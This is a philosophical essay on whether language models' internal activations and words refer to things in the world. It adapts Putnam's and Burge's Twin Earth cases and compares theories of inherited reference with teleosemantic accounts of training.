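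The two models perform the same computations, though their hardware need not be physically identical. This is the sameness that matters to anyone who thinks a model's content depends on its computation. People could check it by comparing two files, whereas nobody could check that two people were in the same internal state in every respect. The models also have the same internal past, because they pass through the same weights at every step of training, just as Burge's patient has the same internal past in both communities.

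### Changing one thing at a time

So far, everything around the two models differs: who wrote the text, who rated the model's answers, where the model runs and who studies it. If the contents differ, any of these could be the reason. Each variant below starts with a model that belongs entirely to Earth and replaces one thing with its Twin Earth counterpart. The weights stay the same throughout.

**The origin of the text.** Suppose the developers on Earth lose their collection of text and unknowingly train on a copy of Twin Earth's. If the "water" activation is now about XYZ, its content depends on which liquid the writers dealt with. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) give a reason to expect this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* A model's training data consists of strings whose histories link them to things in the world, and they argue that these histories may be enough to make the model's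 words refer. The model doesn't need access to the histories, just as Oscar₁ didn't need to know any chemistry.

**The people who gave the training labels.** After the first stage of training, developers commonly pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose the text comes from Earth but the raters live on Twin Earth. The model gives two answers to a question about what a feverish child should drink, one suggesting water and the other gin. The raters prefer water because XYZ is good for feverish children, but raters on Earth would have made the same choice, so the effect on the weights is the same. The questions have to avoid chemistry because present-day raters will have heard of it. This variant tests whether content depends on what the training rewarded. If it does, the activation might be about XYZ even though every author in the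 collection was writing about H₂O.

In this version of the case, the training text and ratings come from Earth, but the finished model runs at a reservoir on Twin Earth, where staff type in reports about the water level and act on its advice. The activation regularly occurs when staff report on XYZ, and it leads them to open and close gates that hold back XYZ. A theory on which a state represents whatever it currently carries information about would favour XYZ as the activation's content, while one that looks to the period of learning would favour H₂O.

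**The researcher who names the feature.** In the last variant, the model comes entirely from Earth, but a visitor from Twin Earth trains the probe and labels the direction "water", meaning XYZ. Only her notes connect the model to XYZ. If her label changed the content, two researchers studying the same model could give it two contents at once. It seems more natural to say that her label is wrong, although no further experiment on the model would reveal the mistake, whereas testing on new sentences can reveal that a probe has picked up sentence length instead. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) hold that symbols have no intrinsic meaning and that meaning is part of each symbol user's experience, so they would first ask to whom the activation is meaningful. On that view, the visitor and her colleague on Earth could both be right about what the direction means to them, but they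 would not be disagreeing about anything in the model.

Someone who judges that the content changes in one variant has found a factor that matters. Judging that it stays the same is less informative, because a factor might matter only in combination with another. For example, Twin Earth ratings might change the content for a model that runs at the reservoir but not for one that runs on Earth. Testing every combination of the four factors would take sixteen cases. All of these models have some training history, so none of them settles what to say about a model that has none.

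### A corpus from both worlds

Real training data comes from many communities, and Mandelkern and Linzen think it is right to see a language model as belonging to many speech communities at once. Suppose a developer trains one model on half of Earth's pre-1750 writing combined with a different half of Twin Earth's.

Such a mixture does little harm for many words. British and American writers mean different things by "football", but the surrounding text usually makes clear which game they mean, so a model can learn to produce different activations for the two. But writers on the two planets describe the liquids they call "water" in the same way, so the model has nothing from which to learn a distinction. A probe trained to predict which planet a new passage came from would do no better than chance.

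The activation might be about both liquids, just as the English word "jade" applies to two different minerals. The model's word "water" would then apply to more things than it does for any author the model learned from. Alternatively, the activation might be about H₂O when the model reads a passage from Earth and about XYZ when it reads one from Twin Earth. That preserves what each author meant, but activations with the same numbers could then differ in content depending on where the passage came from. Or there may be no fact about which liquid the activation is about, and "both" is no better an answer than either liquid alone.

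Changing the proportions makes the first answer less attractive. If a single novel from Twin Earth were added to Earth's collection, few people would say that the model now represented both liquids. But unless content can be a matter of degree, it is hard to explain why one novel would make no difference when half the collection would make a large one.

### A model that moves

The deployment variant also raises a question about time. Burge's Adam keeps his Earth word when he visits Twin Earth, but many externalists think that if he stayed for decades, the word would gradually come to apply to the local liquid, XYZ. By then he would have drunk XYZ every day, talked about it with his neighbours and formed thousands of memories of it.

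A model can run for years with its weights unchanged. If its "water" activation is about H₂O when it arrives on Twin Earth and about XYZ ten years later, the activation's content has changed without any change in the weights. This is consistent with externalism, but it is stranger than Adam's case, in which a great deal happens inside him. If the developers update the model with new text from Twin Earth, its weights change and it becomes a model trained on a mixed corpus.

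Developers can also copy a model and run it on both planets at once. The copies' internal states have the same content if the training text determines that content, but different contents from the first day if present surroundings determine it.

When a user on Twin Earth asks a model "is the water safe to drink?", the user means XYZ by "water", but the model processes the word with weights trained on text from Earth. Chalmers describes a related case, in which someone says "that person is hungry" and a thinker limited to text replies "OK, that person", borrowing the speaker's reference to somebody the thinker cannot see. A model might borrow the user's reference for "water" in the same way. Its answer would then be about XYZ, even if "water" in a story it wrote unprompted was about H₂O.

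### The arthritis version

A case in Burge's style would keep the lakes the same and change only how a community uses a word such as "arthritis". The two models would be exact twins only if both communities produced the same training text.

Two language models trained in Burge's two communities would almost certainly learn different things and have different weights. Burge's patient can be the same in both communities because he has read and heard so little about arthritis. Burge notes that a standard, non-technical dictionary would have shown him his mistake. Developers train models on dictionaries, as well as medical textbooks and patients' letters. In one community these texts say that arthritis affects only the joints, and in the other they describe cases of it in the thigh.

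Exact twins quickly become unlikely as the training set grows. Suppose that only one document in a million reveals what the word "arthritis" covers. A random sample of a million documents has about a 37 percent chance of containing no such document. For ten million documents, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Developers could delete the revealing passages, but they would first have to find them all. Or they could train a small model on casual conversation in which people mention their arthritis without saying what the word covers, and that model would resemble Burge's patient quite closely.

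Putnam's elm example has the same problem. On a planet where people call beeches "elms", botanists would write that elms have smooth grey bark. Even Burge's version of Twin Earth, in which the chemists know the formulas but Adam does not, fails for a model that reads what the chemists write. Exact twins are easiest to get when no author has recorded the difference between the worlds, as with water before 1750.

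When the texts differ, the argument about identical weights no longer applies. A researcher could compare the two models and find that one treats "arthritis in the thigh" as a mistake. An internalist would accept this as an internal difference that explains the difference in content. The community's use still affects content, but it does so by changing what is inside the model. Burge's argument therefore applies less well to a broadly trained model than to a person, because the argument depends on someone who uses a word without having learned how others use it.

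### What the construction assumes

The twins' activations can differ in content only if they have content, and some researchers doubt that a language model's states or words mean anything. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, mentions the view that treating a model's text as meaningful is a useful fiction, but argues for the opposite. Chalmers does not go so far as to claim that language models think. Someone who thinks the "water" activation represents nothing can accept every step about identical weights and still deny that either twin represents a liquid.

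Koch argues that the words a model produces can refer to things, as do Mandelkern and Linzen. An externalist needs a further reason to conclude that the model's activations represent those things, because a printed word can refer to water even though nothing inside the printer represents water. One such reason would be evidence that the activation is what makes the model use the word as people do.

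The construction also doesn't determine which content an activation has. The activation could be about the word "water" itself. Chalmers calls it a tricky question whether a language model's states are mainly about words or also about the world, since the model is first trained to predict words. If the activation is about the word, the twins may well have the same content, because the spelling and the surrounding sentences are the same on both planets.

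Even if the activation is about something in the lakes, the comparison with XYZ leaves several candidates. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects to Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's history cannot explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen. The history can explain only why the word doesn't refer to XYZ, which wasn't there when people used it. The same problem arises for activations. The activation makes the model more likely to write about drinking, rivers and rain, which suggests a liquid rather than a chemical element. But it has the same effects on Twin Earth, so they give no reason to choose H₂O over XYZ. An externalist who wants the content to be water therefore seems to need both the activation's role in the model, to pick out a liquid, and something outside the model, to determine which liquid.

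## The view that internal states inherit reference from the training text

If something outside a model determines whether its internal states refer to H₂O or XYZ, the history of the words in its training text is an obvious candidate. Several philosophers argue that this history is enough for the model's word "water" to refer to water. Most of them leave open whether the activation behind the word also refers to water.

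### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen argue from the example of Luke, a student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. His message is also false, because it is about Peano. If Luke's word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true.

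So Luke can refer to Peano even though he knows almost nothing about him and could not tell him apart from Gödel. He can do this because he belongs to a chain of use. He took the name from the article, its author took it from somebody else, and the chain leads back to people who knew Peano. No such chain connects Peano to a sentence that ants happen to trace in the sand.

A language model trained on the same article might produce the same false sentence. Those who deny that the model's "Peano" refers to anyone usually argue that the model has only received strings of characters, and that a string's shape does not determine what it is about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the string's history can determine this, even if the model knows nothing of that history, since Luke's "Peano" refers although he is mistaken about its history.

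Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. Once Izzy writes fluently, most people would accept that he refers to Peano when he uses the name. The case is good evidence that isolation from things does not prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human mind and a model may lack whatever lets him join the chain of use that links the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that whether models can join the chain is the central question and don't claim to have settled it, though they think models' ability to converse in ordinary ways counts in favour of the view that they can. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, both internalists, reject the whole approach.

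### Training in place of an intention

Saul Kripke, whose account of names lies behind the example, thought that a speaker joins a chain only if he intends to use the name with the same reference as the person he learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has no such intention, so he is not referring to the emperor. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, and therefore no intentions, but argues that their words can refer anyway.

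Koch's argument separates learning a name from using it later. A person who learns a name has to tie her future use to the use she heard, normally by forming an intention. After that she can use the name without thinking about it, and it keeps its reference unless she decides to use it differently. A model without intentions can't make that decision, so it automatically meets the condition on later use. For learning, Koch points to the first stage of training, which adjusts the weights until the model uses words as the training text does. Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases like the aardvark, and this kind of training excludes them too.

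The argument also applies to what philosophers call paradigm terms, such as "water", "gold" and "money". People introduced these words for certain samples and anything of the same type, then passed the words on as they do names.

Using a word as the text does can mean putting it in the same sorts of sentences or applying it to the same things, and training directly enforces only the first. Koch can reply that training only has to keep the model in the chain of use, which then determines what the word refers to. That seems right for the first stage of training. Later stages reward answers that people prefer, whether or not those answers use words as the original text did, and could in principle change how the model uses a word. Koch notes that someone could build a system that departs from human usage.

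### Cappelen and Dever's repair of Kripke

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that turns a loan applicant's financial and social media data into a credit score. An applicant named Lucie scores 550 and asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Her bank shows her a diagram of ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections between them, but this doesn't help her understand.

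They think she is looking in the wrong place, as is much interpretability research. They compare it to studying banknotes and gold coins under a microscope to find out what makes them valuable. Examining the paper's threads instead of its atoms doesn't help, because money's value comes from what people do with it. They argue that content likewise depends on a system's environment and society. Their position is milder than the comparison suggests, since they allow that internal states may help determine content.

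They also criticise their fellow externalists for building theories around human beings. On Kripke's account, a name starts with a baptism, in which somebody points at a thing or describes it, and then passes between people who intend to preserve its reference. Nothing in SmartCredit's history looks like either. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more general pattern of which human baptism is one instance, and find it in training:

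1. People mark old cases as "high risk" or "low risk". These marks are training labels.
2. The network produces an output for each case, and a scoring function measures how well the outputs match the labels.
3. A training program changes the network's weights to improve the score.
4. After enough rounds, the output expresses the property that the network was trained against, which is being high risk.

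It is hard to say exactly which property this is. For example, a programmer might mislabel three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The property that fits all the labels is then "high risk, or one of A, B and C". The programmer's intention would rule this property out, if designers' intentions can give a system content.

The choice of scoring function makes a difference too. Take a borrower who really is high risk, and compare a network that puts the probability at 0.01 with one that puts it at 0.001. Two common penalties are

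squared error: (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.980 and (1 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.998

logarithmic: −log₁₀(0.01) = 2 and −log₁₀(0.001) = 3

Squared error penalizes the worse guess less than 2 percent more than the better one, while the logarithmic rule penalizes it 50 percent more. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. Its output might then mean "high risk" under a theory of content built on squared error, but "a bitcoin speculator, or high risk" under one built on logarithms. They propose choosing whichever theory would give interpreters the most knowledge, so what the output means can depend on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators.

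This repair works better for a credit-scoring model than for a language model. The label "high risk" is somebody's judgment about a borrower. In the first stage of training, a language model's prediction is scored against the next token in the text, which is not a judgment that any water is present. Applied literally, the repair implies that the model's outputs are about which token comes next. To explain how they could be about lakes and rivers, an externalist has to rely on the other half of Kripke's account, in which speakers pass on words that already refer.

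### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag's objection, that wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, rests on a general view of explanation. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. Paresis, a form of paralysis, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, and in about one in ten of them. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and José and Maryan do not, provided that they never had untreated syphilis, but it does not explain why he has paresis and another untreated patient does not. Similarly, the history of "water" can explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

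Speakers' deference to chemists does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O, because oxygen is also present when chemists use the word. Considering only chemists' uses of the word for pure samples does not help, because chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which is not pure. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who wants water for a warm bath will accept a mixture of isotopes that would ruin a more sensitive experiment. Ostertag doubts that anyone could explain how ordinary speakers defer to exactly the right uses without bringing in the speakers' beliefs, which the appeal to history was supposed to make unnecessary.

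The objection refutes the claim that history alone fixes reference, but it applies to people's words as much as to a model's. Something must make our word apply to the liquid rather than to one of its elements. Perhaps it is the intention Putnam described, to name whatever is the same *liquid* as the sample. Whatever it is, it fixed the word's reference before anyone assembled the training text, and a model that borrows the word doesn't have to fix it again, just as Luke doesn't have to settle whether "Peano" names the man or his beard.

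Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model intends to refer, or if reference turns out not to require deferring to other speakers. He doubts that either condition holds.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions are indispensable and that models have none of the right kind:

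1. What someone produces has a literal meaning only if the producer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models lack these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

The argument for the first premise uses the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport, and they take her to mean that. Yet what she said seems false. Her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about, even though nobody listening could have guessed it. The argument also relies on a general point: any string of letters could mean anything under some convention, so a speaker must somehow latch on to one set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious. It can consist in the fact that one of Sita's two concepts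 of a bat, and not the other, explains why she said what she did.

For the second premise, they argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. It would also have one list for "Muhammad", drawn from text about many people. The name might then refer to nobody, or always to a famous boxer, even when the model is giving some other Muhammad his credit score.

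This is true only of a model's first layer. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that later layers replace this list with ones that depend on the surrounding text. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research finding that in BERT, an earlier model, the activations for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. Some evidence also suggests that models have internal states that explain their words in the way Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. For example, Anthropic's researchers changed Claude's rhyme from "rabbit" by altering an activation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still object that this state might concern only the word "rabbit", not the animal.

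Grindrod rejects the first premise. He argues that philosophers have been testing models against theories of how *thoughts* come to be about things, when they should use theories of how *words* do. Unlike thoughts, words can draw on a language that already exists, so a model could fail every test for meaningful thought and still produce meaningful words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* has a meaning, although the copier intends nothing, because the machine preserves what Rachel Carson wrote. They disagree with the inheritance view about whether training preserves meaning well enough. To argue that it doesn't, they imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on the community's writings would have the same weights as one trained on English. They infer that models respond to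 the statistics of text and not to whether anyone could understand it. But speakers of English* understand their own writings, so the example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible. An externalist expects the same weights to have different meanings when the training texts do, as on Twin Earth.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the outputs seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them, and choose the interpretation from which they can learn most. Cappelen and Dever's rule is similar, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye use theirs only to decide which pretence is useful. They are right that usefulness alone doesn't give an output content. The case of Muhammad also shows that an output may have no definite reference when neither the conversation nor the activations single anyone out, but neither point shows that every output is meaningless.

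### Names that a model coins

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised a different problem in 2024. They argue that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing, much as a photocopy does. But a name that the model makes up has no earlier use to inherit from. For example, a woman describes a stray cat that visits her garden and asks a chatbot to name it. The chatbot suggests "Pemberton" and adds that Pemberton may need shelter before the first frost. The name seems to refer to her cat, even though the training text only mentions other Pembertons.

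Koch thinks a model could introduce a name through a description, such as "the grey cat in your garden", in which every word already refers. That explains how the name could single out the cat. But Koch replaces intentions with a training process that makes the model keep using words as others used them, which doesn't help with a word nobody has used before. In this example, the woman can make "Pemberton" the cat's name by accepting it. Nobody does this when a model working alone invents a name for a software fault and uses it in notes that no one reads.

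Grindrod describes a middle position based on the work of the philosopher Gareth Evans. In this position, a model can use existing names meaningfully but can't be a producer, one of the people whose dealings with a thing sustain the practice of naming it. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the names that models coin would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. Some philosophers ascribe such states to anything whose behaviour the states explain well, and these philosophers might accept that explanation.

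Names that users coin in conversation limit the inheritance view but don't refute it, since most of the words in a model's output were already in its training text. The coined names would have to get their reference after training. Two women could each name a cat "Pemberton", send identical messages about their identical-looking cats, and get the same reply from the same activations. If "Pemberton" refers to a different cat in each conversation, the difference comes from who wrote the message.

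### From words to internal states

Most of these arguments concern words. Cappelen and Dever start with SmartCredit's outputs and leave internal states that never appear as output for later. Koch's argument is meant to work even if a model has no mental states. This makes it easier to argue that the words refer, but harder to infer anything about the activations, because a word's reference reveals less about the system that produced it when it requires less of that system.

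Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means. The training history can't settle this by itself, because every neuron in the network went through the same training on the same cases. If that history alone fixed content, they would all have the same content. Even if a neuron's content depends on facts outside it, as a banknote's value does, we need to know which examples shaped each neuron and what each one does before we can assign them different contents.

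An externalist could connect a feature to the chain behind a word with two conditions. A feature would refer to water if

1. passages in which people used words to refer to water shaped it during training, and
2. it helps to make the model use those words as people do.

Koch comes closest to the first condition when he adapts Evans's theory of names. Evans held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch suggests that a model's counterpart to this information is its stored data about which words surround the name. The data came from the writing of people who got their information, directly or indirectly, from the thing named.

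The first condition isn't enough, because passages about water also shaped how the model handles commas. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to a similar proposal on the ground that not every effect of a cause represents that cause. The second condition excludes a comma feature, and researchers can test that condition by intervening on the feature. They could also test the first by retraining the model without those passages, though this would be expensive. Neither test would show whether the people who wrote the passages had H₂O or XYZ in their environment.

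An opponent can accept both conditions and still compare the feature to a printer's metal type, which helps to produce the word "water" without representing water. The best reply is that the feature looks more like a concept than a piece of type if it also affects what the model writes about thirst, floods and boiling kettles. But this reply relies on the feature's role inside the model, so an internalist can make it too.

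### Features that serve many words

Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge's name in several languages, so a feature need not belong to any single word. A water feature might be active at "eau" and "Wasser", and also at "it" in "the water was cold, but she drank it". The word "it" has no chain of use leading to water in particular, so a feature can't simply take its reference from whichever word it is active on. The feature would have to get its reference from the whole range of passages that shaped it.

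Having several chains causes no problem when they all lead to the same liquid, but translations don't always match exactly. The German word "Schnecke" covers both snails and slugs. A feature might help a model produce "snail", "escargot" and "Schnecke". The English and French words lead back to snails, while the German one leads back to both animals. If the feature refers to its main source, its content depends on how much German the developers included in the training text, and they could change it by adding more. If its content varies with the language of the passage, the same activation can mean different things in different documents.

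Unlike XYZ and water, slugs and snails differ in ways that people write about. A researcher could check whether the feature makes the model expect a shell, which would be some evidence that the feature refers to snails. Researchers also need evidence from inside the model when several features correspond to one word, as they did with Anthropic's two "green" features.

### Training text written by models

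Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Suppose model B learns only from the output of model A, which learned from people. If A's words refer, Koch's argument also applies to B, because training makes B use words as A did, so the chain runs from people through A to B. If A's words mean nothing, B has no reference to inherit, although it might answer questions just as well.

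Cappelen and Dever give three examples that test when a change to a network preserves its reference:

- Someone trains a network to recognise ducks in Oslo and emails a copy to Austin.
- A program takes a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and rewrites its weights, using a description of an eider's colouring, so that it recognises eiders.
- A cancer detector keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might end up finding cancers that its trainers missed, discover a better medical category, or drift into tracking a useless mixture of blood measurements.

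They don't settle these cases. The copy in Austin seems the easiest, since its weights have the same origin and only their location has changed. The eider network is harder because it never saw an eider, though the people who wrote the description presumably had. The same process of adjustment could make the detector represent cancer more accurately or stop representing it altogether.

Something similar could happen over several generations of models. Suppose model A occasionally describes elms as having the smooth grey bark of beeches. Model B learns the mistake from A's text and makes it more often, and a few generations later everything a model writes about "elms" fits beeches. On Kripke's account, the word still refers to elms because nobody along the way adopted it for a new purpose, so what the model writes about them is mostly false. On Evans's account, the word refers to beeches because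 the information now comes mainly from them. Human names have shifted in this way. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding.

Kripke's and Evans's accounts give the same result for a model that learned from accurate human writing, but different results for its descendants. If a researcher found the last model's "elm" feature and labeled it "elm", the label would be right on Kripke's account and wrong on Evans's. Inspecting the weights would not settle which account is correct.

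## The view that training gives internal states content by selecting them

Teleosemantics starts with internal states, whereas the inheritance view starts with words and then has to extend to the activations behind them. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents something if selection kept the state because it tracked that thing or guided action on it. Philosophers developed these theories to explain the minds of animals, and several now apply them to language models, with training in place of natural selection.

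### How selection makes error possible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) discusses a simpler theory that makes error impossible. On this theory, a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose Joan glimpses a small fox and believes she has seen a cat. Since a fox caused the state, its content must be "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan's belief true. The same reasoning would make every other mistaken belief true.

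Functions leave room for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because natural selection preserved such glands for doing so. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In a standard example, a frog snaps at any small black thing that flies past, but the habit lasted because most of those things were flies. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in concluding that the frog's task is to catch flies, or perhaps anything nutritious. The frog fails at this task when it catches a black speck that is neither a fly nor nutritious, even though its eye responds to the speck as it would to a fly.

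Selection can happen within a single lifetime. Shea also counts learning from feedback and whatever helps a single organism to persist. The philosopher Justin Garson's looser definition requires only that some items last while others disappear, even if none of them reproduce. All these versions make content depend on the past, so two creatures that are physical replicas today can represent different things. This makes teleosemantics a form of externalism.

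### What gradient descent keeps

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a passage. Its penalty, the loss L, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The training program then moves each weight θ a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a passage reads "she waited until the water" and continues with "boiled". If the model gives "boiled" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If a stronger connection from its water feature to that word would raise the probability to 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.69, so the update strengthens the connection. Passages about frozen ponds push the other way. A connection that survives training does so because, on balance, it made the actual text more probable.

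Training adjusts a single set of weights, so no rival models compete or reproduce. This doesn't matter on Garson's definition, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training meets the requirement that teleosemantic theories place on selection. Critics can accept this and still dispute what training selects for.

The loss depends only on text. If an author mistakenly wrote that water boils at the same temperature on a mountain as at the seaside, training makes that false continuation more probable. Williams infers that pretraining gives a model the task of producing probable text, true or not. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated a similar worry in 2020 with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns their habits well enough to impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller argue that it doesn't understand the messages it sends, because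 it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

For a teleosemanticist, the fact that a model receives only text doesn't settle what its states represent, because only light reaches a frog's eye and the frog still represents flies. A state's content depends on which property explains why selection kept the state. For the frog, that property is being a fly, or being food, because black specks that weren't food did its ancestors no good. But a state that helps a model predict text about water lowers its loss just as much if no water was involved in producing the text. So pretraining seems to select for tracking text. Grindrod explains that to show otherwise, a teleosemanticist has to find functions that are directed at particular things in the world, and show that representing those things helps the model fulfil those functions.

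### Two routes from training to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can supply such functions. In their view, a state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have kept the state because it carried that information. They think models can meet the first requirement because people's dealings with the world shaped the training text, much as chains of use connect words to things. For the second, they distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it fulfils by doing so.

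The more direct route is preference fine-tuning, the later training on human ratings. Developers often tell the raters to favour accurate answers. Suppose one answer says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and another says that altitude makes no difference. The raters prefer the first answer because it is true, and the update strengthens whatever internal states led to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that these states persist because they carry information about water, so carrying it becomes their function. If one of them later contributes to a false answer, it misrepresents. This can happen often, just as prey animals often flee from things that aren't predators.

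The evidence for this route comes from the instructions that developers give to raters, not from experiments on any feature. These instructions show that accuracy influenced the training as a whole, but not that the water feature lasted because it helped with accuracy. The feature may have formed in pretraining and changed little during fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy, but a claim about one feature would need evidence of how fine-tuning affected it.

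Their second route, which they call more controversial, needs only pretraining. There are far more descriptions of situations than situations. Suppose a collection of text covers 1,000 situations, each in 10,000 standard wordings. A model could memorise all 10 million passages, or learn the situations and the wordings separately, for a total of 11,000 items. A model with limited capacity will predict better if it first identifies which situation a passage describes, so training should favour states that track situations.

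Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is the Othello network, which learned only from transcripts of moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that its activations encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, and interventions show that its predictions depend on this encoding. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and strict rules, and that ordinary text gives such a clear signal only in limited domains. They also suggest that a prompt with worked examples, such as colour names paired with numerical codes, can set a standard of correctness that lasts for one conversation.

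Even in Othello, the argument from efficient prediction supports the claim that a network's states represent a certain structure more than the claim that they represent a particular thing. On Twin Earth, the same transcripts could record a dance in which dancers on a grid of 64 squares swap red sashes for blue ones according to Othello's rules. The networks trained on Earth and Twin Earth would have the same weights, and tracking the dancers would lower the loss as much as tracking the discs. Only the origin of the transcripts could make one network's states about discs and the other's about dancers.

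### Word statistics, human beliefs or facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies teleosemantics and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that features in a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. It adds that a model may not need states directed at the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned.

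Raters' beliefs usually match the facts, so the cases that matter are those where they don't. Many people believe that water drains from a sink in opposite directions north and south of the equator. The Earth's rotation is far too weak to do this in an ordinary sink, but raters who believe it will prefer an answer that repeats it. The reward would change if their beliefs were different, but not if only the facts about sinks were. The frog's case is different because a speck it mistakes for food still leaves it hungry. When a false answer satisfies a rater, no later stage in that round of training penalizes the error.

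This is a good reason to think that ratings based on opinion select for tracking opinion, but it doesn't cover all fine-tuning. If raters check an answer with a thermometer, the temperature affects the reward. Developers also reward models for writing programs that pass automatic tests, and nobody's opinion decides whether a program passes. Training labels could therefore give one feature the function of tracking facts and another the function of tracking beliefs, depending on how the labels were made.

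The Twin Earth problem returns if features track raters' beliefs, because raters on Earth have beliefs about water and raters on Twin Earth have beliefs about twin water. Co-occurrence statistics are the same on both planets, so pretrained models on the two planets would have the same content if they represented only those statistics. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* considers whole models rather than their features and gives another answer, that a language model represents a class of appropriate writing that its makers construct.

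### A link borrowed from the raters

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023) accepts that training selects but denies that this connects the model to the world. The same frog that represents the fly also eats or starves. In preference fine-tuning, the rater has drunk and boiled water, while the model receives only a number for how good its answer was. Any connection between the model's selection history and the world comes from the raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes a similar point: models are open to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and ratings, and those people can distort the truths.

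Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it stops responding when the fly leaves. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's weights, but putting out a fire changes nothing in the model. In Cojocariu's example, settlers on Mars bring a model trained on Earth. They soon use "outside" differently, because there is no breathable air outside. The model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text from Mars.

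The Mars example fits teleosemantics better than Cojocariu allows. If someone moved a frog to a pond with drifting black seeds, the frog would keep snapping at them, and its states would misrepresent the seeds as flies because selection took place elsewhere. The model's suggestion can be a mistake about Mars in the same way. Many human thoughts also lack this kind of coupling, since nothing can now happen in ancient Carthage to affect what anyone thinks about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to worries about dependence on humans by distinguishing how a state got its content from whether it has any. For example, most people can think about enriched uranium only because other people have handled it.

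The comparison is weaker than it seems, because someone who has only read about uranium has still touched metal, felt heat and been ill, while a model that handles only text has borrowed all its links to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence differs substantially from the biological case. Teleosemantics was developed from examples of creatures with direct links of their own, and those examples don't settle whether a system can borrow every link it has.

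Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a language model's states don't gain new content just because the model controls a robot. In the robot system SayCan, for example, a language model splits a request into steps that the robot can carry out, but nobody trains the model on whether the robot succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière think states can gain new content in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, where training keeps some states because they help the robot act successfully. The complaint that the content is borrowed is weaker for these systems, although Cojocariu holds that learning from large batches of data can't replace a history of encountering things one at a time.

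### Correspondences that the model exploits

Williams bases content on a different relation, structural correspondence, in which internal states pair up with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In a rat's brain, for example, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is at one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. Some scientists think rats use this pattern to plan routes. Language models contain similar patterns. Abdou and colleagues found that activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which historical events line up by date.

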